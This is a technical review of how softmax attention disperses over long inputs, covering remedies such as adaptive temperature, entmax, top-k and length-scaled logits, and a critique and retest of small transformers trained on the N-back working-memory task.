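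On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the logit spreads ranged from 2.28 to 14.78 across the heads of Gemma 2B, with an average of 5.69. In the 7B model they ranged from 0.09 to 32.74, with a similar average of 5.82. The paper suggests two reasons why training keeps the spreads this small. Noisy labels discourage very large parameters, and the gradient that would push down the logits of competing tokens may vanish once attention is sharp enough.

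A spread puts a ceiling on the weight of any single position. The best case for the target is to have the highest logit while all its competitors share the lowest, so the ceiling comes from the first formula with Δ = δ:

| Logit spread in Gemma 2B | 24 positions | 4,000 positions | 1,000,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.28 (lowest) | 0.30 | 0.002 | 0.00001 |
| 5.69 (average) | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.0003 |
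| 14.78 (highest) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 |

A head with the average spread of 5.69 can give one token at most 7% of its attention weight when there are 4,000 tokens, and at most 93% when there are 24. For 24 tokens, the lemma's upper bound is e^5.69/24, or about 12, which is uninformative because no weight can exceed 1.

The asymptotic result therefore doesn't explain failures on short sequences. A head that spreads its attention over 24 letters either hasn't learned a large enough logit spread or hasn't used it to separate the target from the other letters. The measured logit spreads come from a pretrained model reading code. They show that ordinary training can produce spreads large enough for a task of that length, but not what a small transformer trained on N-back achieves.

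The paper's main experiment also shows how easily the effect of length can be confused with the effects of other difficulties. A model with a single attention head was trained on sets of 5 to 16 items, each with a random priority between 0 and 1 and a class chosen from ten. The model had to name the class of the highest-priority item. Its accuracy fell from 98.6% for 16 items to 53.8% for 1,024 and 12.4% for 16,384, where guessing would give about 10%. The head's attention became nearly uniform as the number of items grew over this range.

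A larger set has more competitors, and its highest priorities are also closer together. The expected difference between the two highest of n random priorities is 1/(n + 1), so it falls from about 0.06 for 16 items to 0.001 for 1,024. The head would therefore have to make much finer distinctions in larger sets even without dispersion.

### Adaptive temperature

If attention disperses because the softmax temperature is fixed, lowering the temperature on long inputs should help. Setting it to zero would put all the weight on the item with the highest logit. On large sets, that was often the wrong item, so the target would get no weight.

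*Softmax is not Enough* proposes choosing the temperature from the entropy of each row. To find the rule, it collected cases in which the correct item did not have the highest logit. For each one it tried temperatures from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1, and kept the one that gave the correct item the most weight. A polynomial fitted to these results predicts the best temperature from the entropy H at τ = 1:

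τ = 1 / (−1.791 + 4.917H − 2.3H² + 0.481H³ − 0.037H⁴)

The method leaves a row unchanged if its entropy is at most 0.5 nats or if the predicted temperature τ is above 1. Among the rows with a gap of 3, row 6 stays unchanged because its predicted τ is 1.06. Row 24 has a predicted τ of 0.46, and applying it raises the target's weight from 0.47 to 0.97.

The gains in the experiment were much smaller, with no change to the trained parameters:

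| Items | Accuracy, ordinary softmax | Accuracy, adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 128 | 89.7% | 89.9% |
| 512 | 70.1% | 72.5% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

The improvements across ten training runs were statistically significant at 64 items and above, but the largest was only 3.9 percentage points. Temperature can't change which item ranks first, so much of the remaining loss probably comes from wrong rankings. That would fit the shrinking differences between priorities.

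The paper fine-tuned Gemma 2B on CLRS-Text, a benchmark of thirty algorithms such as sorting and graph search, with adaptive temperature in every head during training and testing. Accuracy improved on nearly all the algorithms, with heapsort, bubble sort and Kruskal's algorithm among the exceptions. Adding adaptive temperature only at test time did not work well. A number in these tasks often takes up several tokens, so a head may need to spread its weight over all of them, but the rule for setting the temperature had been fitted to a task with a single correct position. The paper calls the method ad hoc and notes that the theorem still applies to it.

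Lowering the temperature multiplies every gap between attention scores by the same factor, including gaps that favour a lure over the target. Changing the queries can also change how the tokens rank. Bansal and colleagues did this by briefly training only a model's query matrices on the text it had just read. This raised Qwen3-4B's scores by an average of 12.6 points on parts of LongBench-v2 and 14.1 points on parts of ZeroScrolls, both long-context benchmarks. Letting the model write more reasoning before its answer helped little on long inputs. A generated token can pass on the target's information only in proportion to its own attention weight on the target, and that weight is diluted in the same way.

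### Entmax and top-k attention

Softmax spreads attention because it never gives any position a weight of exactly zero. Vasylenko and colleagues study a replacement, the α-entmax family of functions, which gives zero weight to every position whose score is below a threshold. The parameter α controls how readily this happens, and α-entmax approaches softmax as α approaches 1.

The arithmetic is simplest for α = 2, known as sparsemax. Each weight is the logit minus a threshold, or zero if the result is negative, and the threshold is set so that the weights sum to one. With one target and K equal competitors, a gap of 1 or more gives the target all the weight for any K. With a gap of 0.5, the target's weight in row n is 0.5 + 0.5/n, which is 0.52 in row 24 and never falls below 0.5. Softmax with the same gap would give the target 0.07 there.

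If only s positions have nonzero weight, the entropy can't exceed ln s, however long the row is. Vasylenko and colleagues prove that normalised entropy stays below 1 in the limit if s grows more slowly than n, for example in proportion to √n. Entmax doesn't guarantee such slow growth, since with equal logits it spreads attention as uniformly as softmax does. It also gives no weight to a target below the threshold.

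With a fixed setting, attention can also become too sparse, because the range of the logits tends to widen as positions are added. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore let each head learn how to scale its logits with length. After training on sequences of 64 tokens, their model reached 95.3% accuracy at 65,000 tokens on a key-value recall task. They also changed the positional encoding, which helped all the methods they compared.

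Top-k attention applies softmax to only the k highest logits, so its entropy is at most ln k. K in the first formula becomes k − 1. In row 24 with a gap of 3, keeping only four positions would raise the target's weight from 0.47 to 0.87 if the target is among the four.

*DashAttention* (Huang, Gonçalves et al., 2026) points out that dispersion can return through the selection step. Some efficient designs divide the text into blocks, average the softmax weights of several heads over the blocks, and keep the k blocks with the highest averages. The averaged weights disperse as the number of blocks grows, so the selection becomes noisy. DashAttention selects blocks with entmax instead.

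On RULER, a set of synthetic long-context tests, the 8-billion-parameter version of DashAttention averaged 83.6% at 16,000 tokens. Two top-k designs averaged 78.9% and 55.0%, and ordinary softmax attention over all positions did best, with 85.3%. All four models had been trained further at that length. Dispersion apparently did not limit their scores there, or at least lowered them less than leaving out three quarters of the text did.

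Low entropy doesn't ensure that attention selects the right positions. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, trained small models on texts of 8,000 tokens and measured how their attention entropy changed on longer texts. At 64,000 tokens, it had changed by 2.6 nats with full attention, but by only 0.3 nats with NSA and 0.2 with HiLS, which are both sparse designs. At 128,000 tokens, HiLS found a single hidden fact in every test, while NSA found it in 9% of tests. NSA had increasingly failed to give the top rank to the block containing the fact.

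Sigmoid attention also avoids dispersion because it does not divide a fixed total among items. It computes each weight from that position's logit alone, so adding an item does not lower the target's weight. *Softmax is not Enough* warns that ranking items becomes harder when they do not compete for weight.

### Scaling the logits with length

Since the gap needed grows with the logarithm of length, an obvious remedy is to multiply the logits by that logarithm. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplies them by s ln n, where each head learns its own s. The target's weight becomes

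p = 1 / (1 + K n^(−sΔ))

As n grows, the weight approaches 1 if Δ is greater than 1/s and 0 if Δ is smaller, so the head can stay focused with a constant gap above 1/s. With s = 0.56, the multiplier is 1 in row 6, so the target's weight with a gap of 3 stays at 0.80. In row 24 the multiplier is 1.77, which raises the weight from 0.47 to 0.90.

Nakanishi found the rule by experiment. A model with 162 million parameters learned a separate multiplier for each length up to 1,024 tokens, and the values closely followed a logarithmic curve. Models trained with scalable softmax from the start retrieved a hidden number fairly accurately at about ten times their training length, while models with ordinary softmax failed beyond short texts. Before testing, Nakanishi changed a setting of the position code by a factor of 50. This hurt the ordinary model even on short texts, so the comparison partly measures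 robustness to that change.

*Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that ln n is the right order of growth for the multiplier in a simplified model, where all tokens have the same similarity ρ to each other and a similarity of 1 to themselves. With a multiplier of γ ln n, attention becomes uniform if γ is below 1/(1 − ρ), and each token attends only to itself if γ is above it. This matches Nakanishi's threshold, because the gap here is 1 − ρ.

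Other assumptions give different scaling rules. If the logits are random draws from a normal distribution, scaling them by the square root of ln n is enough to keep attention from spreading out, because the highest of n draws rises as n grows. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) finds that the keys closest to the query determine the critical scale, and *AdaRoPE* (2026) finds that heads with different tasks need different scaling.

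Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, explain the disagreement by counting competitors. For every gap t, let N(t) be the number of positions whose logits lie within t of the highest, including the highest itself. The critical multiplier is the largest value of

ln N(t) / t

over all t. Far below it, the leading positions are indistinguishable in the limit, and far above it entropy falls to zero. When all competitors share one gap Δ, the critical multiplier is ln n / Δ. For a gap of 3, it is 0.60 in row 6 and 1.06 in row 24. Ordinary softmax has a multiplier of 1, which is above the critical value in row 6 and just below it in row 24. The theorem concerns very long rows, but these values agree with the target weights of 0.80 and 0.47.

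A single lure close to the target changes the result. If one lure is only 0.3 below the target, the critical multiplier in both rows is ln 2 / 0.3 = 2.31, since this exceeds both values. A rule based on length alone would sharpen row 24 more than row 6, even though the critical multiplier is the same for both.

Hayase and Karakida tested powers of ln n as multipliers in real models. Qwen-7B-Chat, which uses the first power by default, predicted long texts best with powers between 2 and 2.5. The multipliers that a small GPT model learned for itself followed a power of only 0.4 to 0.5. In every case, the distribution of the logits correctly indicated whether the best power was above or below 1.

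The strongest evidence that dilution itself causes errors comes from much longer inputs. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to read a collection of documents and name the one that answers a question. As the collection grew to 10,000 documents, about a million tokens, the correct document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. Individual heads still ranked that document first more often than the model named it, though their ranking also got worse. Scaling the logits with the logarithm of the number of documents and restricting attention to fewer documents raised the model's success rate on one dataset from 0.2% to 20.0%, close to the 20.2% scored by a conventional search model.

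### Difficulty at a fixed length

Entropy can rise because a row has more positions or because its logits have moved closer together. For nearly uniform attention, *Neural Dimensional Analysis* (2026) separates the two in one formula:

H ≈ ln n − v/2

Here v is the variance of the logits. The first term depends only on length and the second only on how much the logits differ. The approximation fails for focused heads. In row 24 with a gap of 3 it gives 3.00 nats, while the true value is 2.36. For such heads the exact formula is better, and it shows a strong effect of the gap when the length stays at 24:

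| Gap in row 24 | Target weight | Entropy (nats) | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 1.54 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 2.36 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 2.93 | 0.92 |

When one position's logit exceeds all the others by the same gap, an entropy of about 0.8 nats can come from 24 positions with a gap of 5 or from 6 positions with a gap of 3.

Gong and Zhang's N-back sequences had 24 letters at every level of difficulty, so row 24 has 23 competitors in both 1-back and 6-back, and the dispersion lemma predicts no change in entropy with N. If entropy rises with N in rows that have a target, the logits must have changed, perhaps because the head distinguishes the letter N steps back less well from its neighbours. The wider spread that Gong and Zhang saw at later positions does not require such a change, because softmax produces it even when the logit gap is constant.

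The two kinds of difficulty can lower the target's weight by similar amounts but raise entropy by very different amounts. In row 6 with a gap of 3, raising one competitor's score to 0.3 below the target's lowers the target's weight from 0.80 to 0.52 and raises entropy from 0.82 to 1.09 nats. Extending the original row to 24 positions instead lowers the weight to 0.47 and raises entropy to 2.36 nats. The strong competitor in the short row has 38% of the weight, whereas no competitor in the long row has more than about 2%. A false alarm seems more likely in the short row, even though its entropy is less than half that of the long row.

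## Small transformers trained on N-back: entropy rises as accuracy falls

ChatGPT's poor 3-back scores can't come from a lack of space, since 24 letters are a tiny fraction of the text a language model can process at once. In work presented at a 2024 workshop on behavioural machine learning, Gong and Zhang drew on the executive attention theory of Randall Engle, Michael Kane and others. According to this theory, people's working memory is limited by their ability to keep attending to relevant information despite interference, rather than by how much they can store. Gong and Zhang suspected that self-attention limits transformers in a similar way, because a head's attention might be less concentrated on a letter that lies further back.

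### The models and their training

The sequences followed the recipe used for ChatGPT, with 24 letters from an alphabet of 20 consonants, 8 matches and 16 non-matches. For each N from 1 to 6, Gong and Zhang generated 800 sequences for training and 200 for testing. Gong and Zhang's conference poster shows a 1-back example:

ggxlxxtppclpgjccvvtgdddd

The last three letters are all matches. The final "d" has a "d" one, two and three places back, so in a row like this a head can spread its attention across all three without harm, because it still picks up only "d".

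The main model had one layer with one attention head. It represented each letter and each of the 24 positions with a vector of 512 numbers. The head's output went straight to a final layer that computed two numbers, one for "match" and one for "no match". Gong and Zhang left out feed-forward blocks and layer normalisation (a step that keeps vectors at a similar scale), and Gong later described the model as having no residual stream either. Information about earlier letters, including lures, could therefore reach the answer only through the head's attention weights, which makes the model a favourable case for the precision account.

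Gong and Zhang trained 50 models for each N. Each model trained on its 800 sequences for ten epochs, by which point the training loss had levelled off. The models learned from the correct answers at all 24 positions, including the first N, where the answer is always "no match" because there is no letter N steps back.

### Accuracy

Gong and Zhang measured performance by accuracy, not d′. A model that always answers "no match" gets 67% of the letters right, so only accuracy above 67% reflects skill at the task.

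Accuracy fell as N rose. Gong and Zhang used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the models by accuracy and checks whether the ranks differ between groups more than expected by chance. The test statistic H was 38.5 (p < 0.001), and the effect size ε² was 0.25. These figures fit a comparison of 150 models, so the test covered N = 1 to 3. N accounted for about a quarter of the variance in the ranks. The rest was between models trained on the same N, so two models could reach quite different accuracies on the same task.

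The follow-up tests took every possible pair of models from two groups, 2,500 pairs in all, and counted how often the model with the smaller N was more accurate:

| Comparison | Pairs won by the smaller N | Share of pairs | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-back and 2-back | 1,825 | 73% | 0.0002 |
| 1-back and 3-back | 2,096 | 84% | below 0.0001 |
| 2-back and 3-back | 1,665 | 67% | 0.013 |

The difference between the 2-back and 3-back models was the weakest of the three, with the 3-back model more accurate in about a third of the pairs. Up to N = 6, accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of N. On such a curve, accuracy falls as much from 1-back to 2-back as it does from 3-back to 6-back.

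The p-values are hard to interpret because the 50 models for each N may have shared the same data. Gong and Zhang describe one set of training sequences and one set of test sequences for each N. If all 50 models used these sets, the results are not independent, because an unusually easy or hard set would shift all of them together. This is unlikely to explain the whole effect, since the decline is steady over six values of N, but it could explain part of the small gap between 2-back and 3-back.

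### Attention weights and entropy

Gong and Zhang plotted the matrix of attention weights after every epoch. At first each row was almost uniform. Over the ten epochs the weight gathered on the targets, which lie on a diagonal N places left of the main diagonal. This happened faster at early positions than at late ones.

They then compared the accuracy at each position i with the attention weight on position i − N, for N = 1 to 3. Both rose during training. Colouring the same data points by position showed the wider dispersion at later positions, which they attributed to interference from preceding letters.

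Finally, they computed the total entropy of the attention matrix. Average total entropy rose with N as average accuracy fell.

### From a correlation to a cause

The argument from these results to a capacity limit has five steps:

1. During training, accuracy at a position rises along with the weight on its target, so an accurate answer requires most of the weight to be there.
2. Attention is more dispersed at later positions, so competition from preceding letters takes weight away from the target.
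3. As N increases, total entropy rises and accuracy falls.
4. A larger N therefore makes it harder to learn to attend to the right letter, which spreads the weight and causes the errors.
5. Large language models also use self-attention, so the same mechanism may explain their decline on N-back.

The fourth step is a causal claim. In their abstract, Gong and Zhang write that dispersion "might be the cause" of the capacity limit. They put it more strongly in the results, where they write that entropy increases with N, "leading to the decrease in test accuracy", and they repeat this wording in the poster. They report no intervention on attention that would support the stronger claim.

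The third step compares averages for different values of N, so anything else that changes steadily with N would correlate with accuracy just as entropy does. For example, the number of positions without a target rises from one in 1-back to six in 6-back, and the share of matches among the remaining positions rises from 8 in 23 (35%) to 8 in 18 (44%). Both would correlate with accuracy, although neither is a plausible main cause of the errors.

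The evidence for the first step has a similar weakness. As the weight on the target grows during training, the value vectors and the final layer also change, and two quantities that both improve from epoch to epoch will correlate even if neither depends on the other. The first step still seems reasonable as a claim about what the task requires, because it is hard to see how a single-head model could answer well while ignoring the target. But this doesn't show that too little weight on the target explains the errors that remain after training.

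Gong and Zhang's 50 models per N would allow a better test. If dispersion causes errors, models trained on 3-back that have higher entropy should make more errors than those with lower entropy. This comparison holds N constant, and most of the variance in accuracy ranks is between models trained on the same N. A correlation within one N would still not rule out that poor learning caused both the dispersion and the errors. Changing the attention of a trained model, for example by lowering its softmax temperature, would come closer to testing causation, and Gong did this in the 2026 retest.

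### Rows without a target

The first N rows have no target, so they can add as much as ln(N!) nats to the total entropy even if a head attends only to the target in every other row.

Real heads also have some entropy in the rows that do have a target, so the relative size of the effect depends on how focused they are. Suppose a head gives the target a logit that exceeds every competitor's by the same gap, whatever the N, and spreads its attention evenly in rows without a target. Its total entropy over 24 rows would then be:

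| N | Rows without a target | Most they can add (nats) | Total with a gap of 5 (nats) | Total with a gap of 3 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 10.19 | 34.07 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.69 | 10.84 | 34.57 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.79 | 11.86 | 35.30 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.18 | 13.13 | 36.16 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.79 | 14.58 | 37.09 |
| 6 | 6 | 6.58 | 16.18 | 38.06 |

From 1-back to 6-back, the total rises by 59% with a gap of 5 and by 12% with a gap of 3, even though the head separates the target from competitors equally well at every N. From 1-back to 3-back, the range Gong and Zhang concentrated on, the increases are 16% and 4%. A measured rise can count as evidence that attention to the target has become less precise only if it exceeds these increases.

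These totals assume even attention in the target-free rows, which may not hold for a trained head. Attention is almost uniform before training, and a model can learn from position alone that the first N answers are "no match", so training may change the head's attention in those rows very little. But the head could also learn to attend to a single position there, in which case those rows would add almost nothing to the totals.

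Target-free rows probably make the decline in accuracy look smaller than it is, and the rise in entropy look larger. A 6-back model can get a quarter of its answers right without comparing any letters, because those positions have no target. If it does so and its overall accuracy is 85%, it is right at 80% of the positions that have a target, compared with 84% for a 1-back model with the same overall accuracy.

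### Later rows

Softmax spreads attention more widely in later rows even when the logit gap is constant, which is enough to explain the dispersion that Gong and Zhang saw there. Whether this dispersion is harmful depends on whether accuracy also falls at later positions within the same trained model.

The late rows also supply much of the total entropy: for a 1-back head with a gap of 5, the last six rows account for 43% of it. The measure is therefore sensitive to how well a model has learned the end of the sequence, where Gong and Zhang saw the slowest progress.

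Averaging over only the rows that have a target would not make mean entropy comparable across values of N. In 1-back, these rows start at row 2 and have 13 visible positions on average, while in 6-back they start at row 7 and have 15.5. A head with a constant gap of 5 would have a mean entropy of 0.44 nats per row in 1-back and 0.53 in 6-back. Leaving out the first six rows for every N also avoids this difference.

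### Why distance should matter at all

The number of positions competing for attention in each row does not depend on N, so softmax dilution alone does not predict a decline in accuracy as N increases. Gong and Zhang expected one because a head might be less able to stay focused on more distant positions. But their model represents the 24 positions as vectors in a table. If these vectors start out random, as they usually do, the vector for position 10 is at first no closer to that of position 9 than to that of position 4. The head has to learn each pair of positions N steps apart separately, and 6-back has only 18 such pairs, compared with 23 for 1-back.

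The letters next to the target might explain part of the decline in accuracy. In 1-back, only one of the target's neighbours can act as a lure, the letter two steps back, because the other neighbour is the current letter. From 2-back on, both neighbours can. This could make 2-back harder than 1-back, but it would not make 6-back harder than 3-back.

### Models with more heads or layers

Gong and Zhang also trained models with one or two layers and one, two or four heads per layer. Most of the larger models exceeded 95% accuracy on every N-back task they were given, which is about one error per 24-letter sequence. Accuracy still declined slightly as N increased, and Gong and Zhang took this as a sign that transformers have an inherent working memory limit.

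A limit specific to the smallest model would explain the result at least as well. All the variants use softmax attention with a causal mask over the same 24 letters, yet adding a second head or layer removed most of the errors. Scores close to 100% also leave little room to see an effect of N, and a slight decline among them could come from training as easily as from the architecture. The entropy finding concerns only the model with one layer and one head. In a larger model, one head could attend closely to the target while others spread their attention widely for a different purpose, so high entropy in some heads would not necessarily mean that the model was failing to attend to the target.

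### Entropy that training has not yet removed

Attention rows are nearly uniform at the start of training, so high entropy after ten epochs may reflect incomplete learning rather than a limit on how sharply the head can attend. Dispersion might still cause the errors, as the precision account holds, but more training could remove it.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tracked attention entropy while small transformers learned a task with a known correct attention pattern. Each sequence began with 16 random bits, followed by 16 output bits. Each output bit was the parity of three of the random bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The three positions differed for each output bit but were the same in every sequence, so the model had to learn which three to attend to for each prediction.

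A one-layer model with eight heads learned in jumps. The loss stayed level for a long time and then fell abruptly as the model learned a single output bit. In one jump, between training steps 2,500 and 3,000, the entropy of two heads dropped sharply as the loss for one bit fell to zero. Both heads had attended almost uniformly before the jump, and afterwards they together covered the three correct positions for that bit.

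Baherwani and colleagues' entropy is calculated differently from Gong and Zhang's total. They averaged the attention weights over a batch of sequences, then summed −a ln a over only the 16 output rows and the 16 input positions. Averaging first does little harm in this task because the correct positions are the same in every sequence. However, a head can also attend to other output bits, so the weights in each row of this block don't have to sum to one, and the entropy could fall because weight had left the block. Their attention maps show that in this case the weight did gather on the correct positions.

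A simultaneous drop in entropy and loss is again a correlation, but here an intervention also supports the link. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer, one-head model to add up neighbouring numbers in a sequence, and multiplied its attention to the correct positions by a constant. Multiplying by 10 from the start made the model learn faster, while multiplying by 0.5 or 0.2 kept it on the plateau for much longer. They also gave new models parts of a trained one. Models given the trained attention map learned the rest quickly, but those given the trained feed-forward block or token vectors still went through the plateau.

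Baherwani and colleagues instead added a constant c to the logits of the correct positions, which multiplies their attention weight relative to the other positions by e^c. In N-back, adding 3 to the target's logit in row 24 would raise its weight in an untrained, uniform head from 0.04 to 0.47. In the parity task, the model with the added constant learned smoothly and almost at once. When each output bit depended on eight input bits instead of three, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps, while an ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000.

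They also found signs of the same bottleneck in Pythia, a family of language models with versions saved at many stages of training. Abilities such as repeating a string of text appeared abruptly. When they took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the version just after such a jump and inserted them into the version just before, the earlier version gained most of the new ability.

Together these experiments give good evidence that learning where to attend can delay learning of the whole task. They do not show that entropy itself is the cause, because each intervention moved attention weight to the correct positions. A bias of the same size towards a wrong position would lower the entropy of a uniform row just as much.

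Gopalani and Hu's main model also used linear attention instead of softmax, so its attention weights did not have to sum to a fixed total. The plateau still appeared. A model can therefore be slow to learn its attention pattern even without the kind of dilution that the precision account describes.

### What unfinished learning could explain

The learning account explains the slow progress at late positions in Gong and Zhang's models well. Initially, a uniform row 24 gives the target only 4% of the weight, so the target has little influence on the answer and the head receives a weak training signal. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this effect in a simplified attention layer that must find one relevant token among T. The length of the initial plateau in learning was almost exactly proportional to T. In a standard two-layer transformer it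 grew as T^0.8, which would make the plateau about three times as long for 24 positions as for 6. These figures don't apply directly to rows 6 and 24 of an N-back model, because rows of one sequence share their parameters, but in both cases learning is slower when there are more positions to attend over.

The N-back models may not have finished learning, even though their training loss was level after ten epochs. In Baherwani and colleagues' parity task, the loss also looked stable for long stretches before the next sudden change. An N-back model might likewise have learned the correct offset for most rows and be stuck on the rest. The 800 training sequences may also have been too few. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, trained one-layer models to predict tokens that depended on three groups of earlier positions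 of unequal importance. The models learned the groups in order of importance, and those with less training data stopped earlier. With 600 training samples, they concentrated on the first two groups and gave the third hardly any weight. N-back has only one target per row and no such order of importance, so a model may learn more of the task from 800 sequences.

None of this explains why accuracy should fall with N. Baherwani and colleagues found that how hard a pattern is to learn depends on the length of the context and the share of positions the model must attend to. With 8 input bits, their model could learn every version of the parity task. With 32, it learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on exactly one input bit or on all of them. But context length and the share of positions are the same in 1-back and 6-back, where the model has to find one letter in a sequence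 of 24, so they don't explain the fall in accuracy either.

The parity results also count against a simple link between entropy and difficulty. With 16 input bits, attention spread evenly over the correct positions has an entropy of zero for one position, 2.08 nats for eight and 2.77 nats for sixteen. The task was hardest with around eight correct positions and easier towards one or sixteen. One likely reason is the number of possible sets, since there are 12,870 ways to choose eight positions out of sixteen, 16 ways to choose one and a single way to choose all.

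Sathe, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Learning imposes a bottleneck beyond anatomical constraints*, come closer to showing an effect of memory load. They gave a transformer full access to the past context and varied only how many symbols it had to learn to maintain at once. Learning became harder as this number grew, although the model had no fixed limit on storage. If a larger N has the same effect, the drop in N-back accuracy could also come from a learning bottleneck. But a larger N may not place a similar demand on a transformer, which only has to look up one letter in a sequence it can still access in full, whereas people have to keep N letters in mind.

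## Retests of the small transformers: what limits a single attention layer

If dispersion causes the errors of small N-back transformers, sharpening a trained model's attention should improve its performance. Gong tested this in October 2026 on models like those Gong and Zhang had trained two years earlier, and performance mostly got worse. This happened because of how a model with a single attention layer has to compare two letters.

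### The new models

Like the 2024 model, Gong's main model has one attention layer with no residual stream and no feed-forward block. Gong trained 300 of these models, 50 for each N from 1 to 6, each from a different random starting point. Their average d′ fell from 2.67 in 1-back to 2.15 in 6-back. A model that errs equally often on matches and non-matches would get about 9% of letters wrong at a d′ of 2.67 and 14% at 2.15. For some tests, Gong added 420 variants that differ in width, amount of training data or weight decay (a penalty on large parameters).

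The main models trained on up to 960,000 different sequences, with 32 new ones at each of up to 30,000 steps. Gong and Zhang's models trained on the same 800 sequences ten times. Too little data is therefore unlikely to explain the new decline, and a single unusually hard training set can't have affected all the models for one N. Unfinished learning is harder to rule out, because training stopped if the loss on held-out sequences had not improved for 2,000 steps. This could cut off a model on a long plateau like those that Baherwani and colleagues saw in their parity task.

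### Why a fixed average cannot compare two letters

The only step after attention in this model is linear. Each visible letter contributes to a single decision variable in proportion to its attention weight, and the model outputs "match" if the total exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the alphabet has only two letters, b and k, and the head always splits its weight equally between the current letter and the target. At full weight, a "b" would add 1 to the decision variable and a "k" would add 0.

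| Current letter | Target | Correct answer | Decision variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | b | match | 1 |
| k | k | match | 0 |
| b | k | no match | 0.5 |
| k | b | no match | 0.5 |

A threshold of 0.75 detects the match between two b's but misses the match between two k's. Changing how much each letter contributes doesn't help, even if a letter contributes a different amount as the current letter than as the target. The two matches together contain each letter once in each role, and so do the two non-matches, so the decision variables for the matches have the same sum as those for the non-matches. Therefore, no threshold can have both matches above it and both non-matches below it.

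A feed-forward block after the attention layer could solve the problem, for example by answering "match" whenever the variable is far from 0.5. Gong and Zhang left these blocks out, which removed the simplest way for the model to compare two letters once it had found them.

Adding heads to the same layer would not remove the restriction, because a sum of several fixed averages is still a sum of separate contributions from each letter. The extra heads would only give the model more attention patterns it could use to signal a match.

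Gong extends the argument to the full alphabet with a bound on the average decision variable r:

|E[r | match] − E[r | non-match]| ≤ u · (D₁ + D₀)

Here u is the most that any item can add to the decision at full weight. D₁ is the average distance of the attention weights from a fixed pattern on matches, and D₀ is the average distance from the same pattern on non-matches. The bound holds for any fixed pattern. If the attention weights always equal that pattern, both distances are zero, and the average decision variable is the same for matches and non-matches.

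The proof relies on the sequences being generated in a way that treats all letters alike, so any single position is as likely to hold a "t" on a match as on a non-match. The two cases differ only in the combination of letters at two positions, which a fixed average doesn't capture. The distributions for matches and non-matches could still differ in shape, so slight sensitivity is possible.

Gong tested this by replacing the attention of all 720 models with a fixed mix of the current position i and the target position i − N. Both letters then reached the output on every trial, with no weight on any other position. At every N, d′ stayed within 0.07 of zero.

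### Signalling a match by moving attention

A one-layer model can still detect a match because attention logits depend on pairs of letters. Gong treats each logit as a sum of two terms:

s(i, j) = c(x(i), x(j)) + p(i − j)

The content term c depends on the current letter x(i) and the earlier letter x(j), and the position term p depends on the distance between them. If c is larger for identical letters, the target gets more weight on a match than on a non-match. The linear step can use this difference if the target adds a different amount to the decision than the positions that lost weight.

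Suppose a head splits its attention weight between the target and one other position. At full weight, the target would add 1 to the decision variable and the other position would add 0, so the decision variable equals the target's weight.

| Behaviour of the head | Target weight on a match | Target weight on a non-match | Difference | Entropy on a match (nats) | Entropy on a non-match (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
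| Always entirely on the target | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always split evenly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| On the target only when it matches | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly on the target, more so on a match | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| The same head sharpened with τ = 0.5 | 0.997 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.33 |

The head that always attends entirely to the target has perfect precision and zero entropy, but its output is useless for the task. The head that moves to the target only on a match also has zero entropy and makes no errors. Sharpening the fourth head lowers its entropy on both kinds of trial and puts more weight on the target, but it halves the difference that carries the answer. Whether d′ also falls depends on how much the decision variable varies within each kind of trial.

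Both terms of the logit were necessary in the trained models. Without the content term, d′ stayed within 0.04 of zero. Without the position term, it was between −0.28 and −0.03, because content alone can't distinguish a repeat at distance N from a repeat at any other distance.

Gong then measured how much the weight on the target changed between match and non-match trials. Across the 300 main models, the size of this change correlated with d′ at 0.62 (Spearman's ρ, which compares ranks). This supports the idea that the models work by shifting attention. However, the correlation pools models trained on six different tasks, so part of it could arise because both quantities vary with N. The original correlation between entropy and accuracy has the same weakness.

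The direction of the change also depended on N. In 1-back, every model attended more to the target when it matched. Only 48% did in 4-back and 18% in 6-back, while the rest attended less to the target when it matched. Attending less can signal a match just as well if the linear step treats a lower target weight as evidence of a match.

This complicates Gong and Zhang's reasoning, based on N = 1 to 3, that an accurate answer requires most of the weight to be on the target. In a model that moves weight away from matching letters, more weight on the target would be evidence against a match.

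### Off-target weight as part of the computation

In the illustration, when the letters don't match, weight goes to the position that adds 0 to the decision. Without that position, the target would get all the weight on every trial and the signal would disappear. Weight on positions other than the target can therefore help a one-layer model even when those positions hold no relevant letter.

To test this in the trained models, Gong kept only the models' own attention weight on the current letter and the target. d′ fell from 2.70 to 0.63 in 1-back and from 2.18 to 1.32 in 6-back, whereas on the precision account, removing the competitors should have helped. (The starting values differ slightly from the main models' because this test used all 720 models.) The false-alarm rate in 1-back rose from 3% to 67%, so weight elsewhere had apparently kept the models from answering "match" when the letters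 differed.

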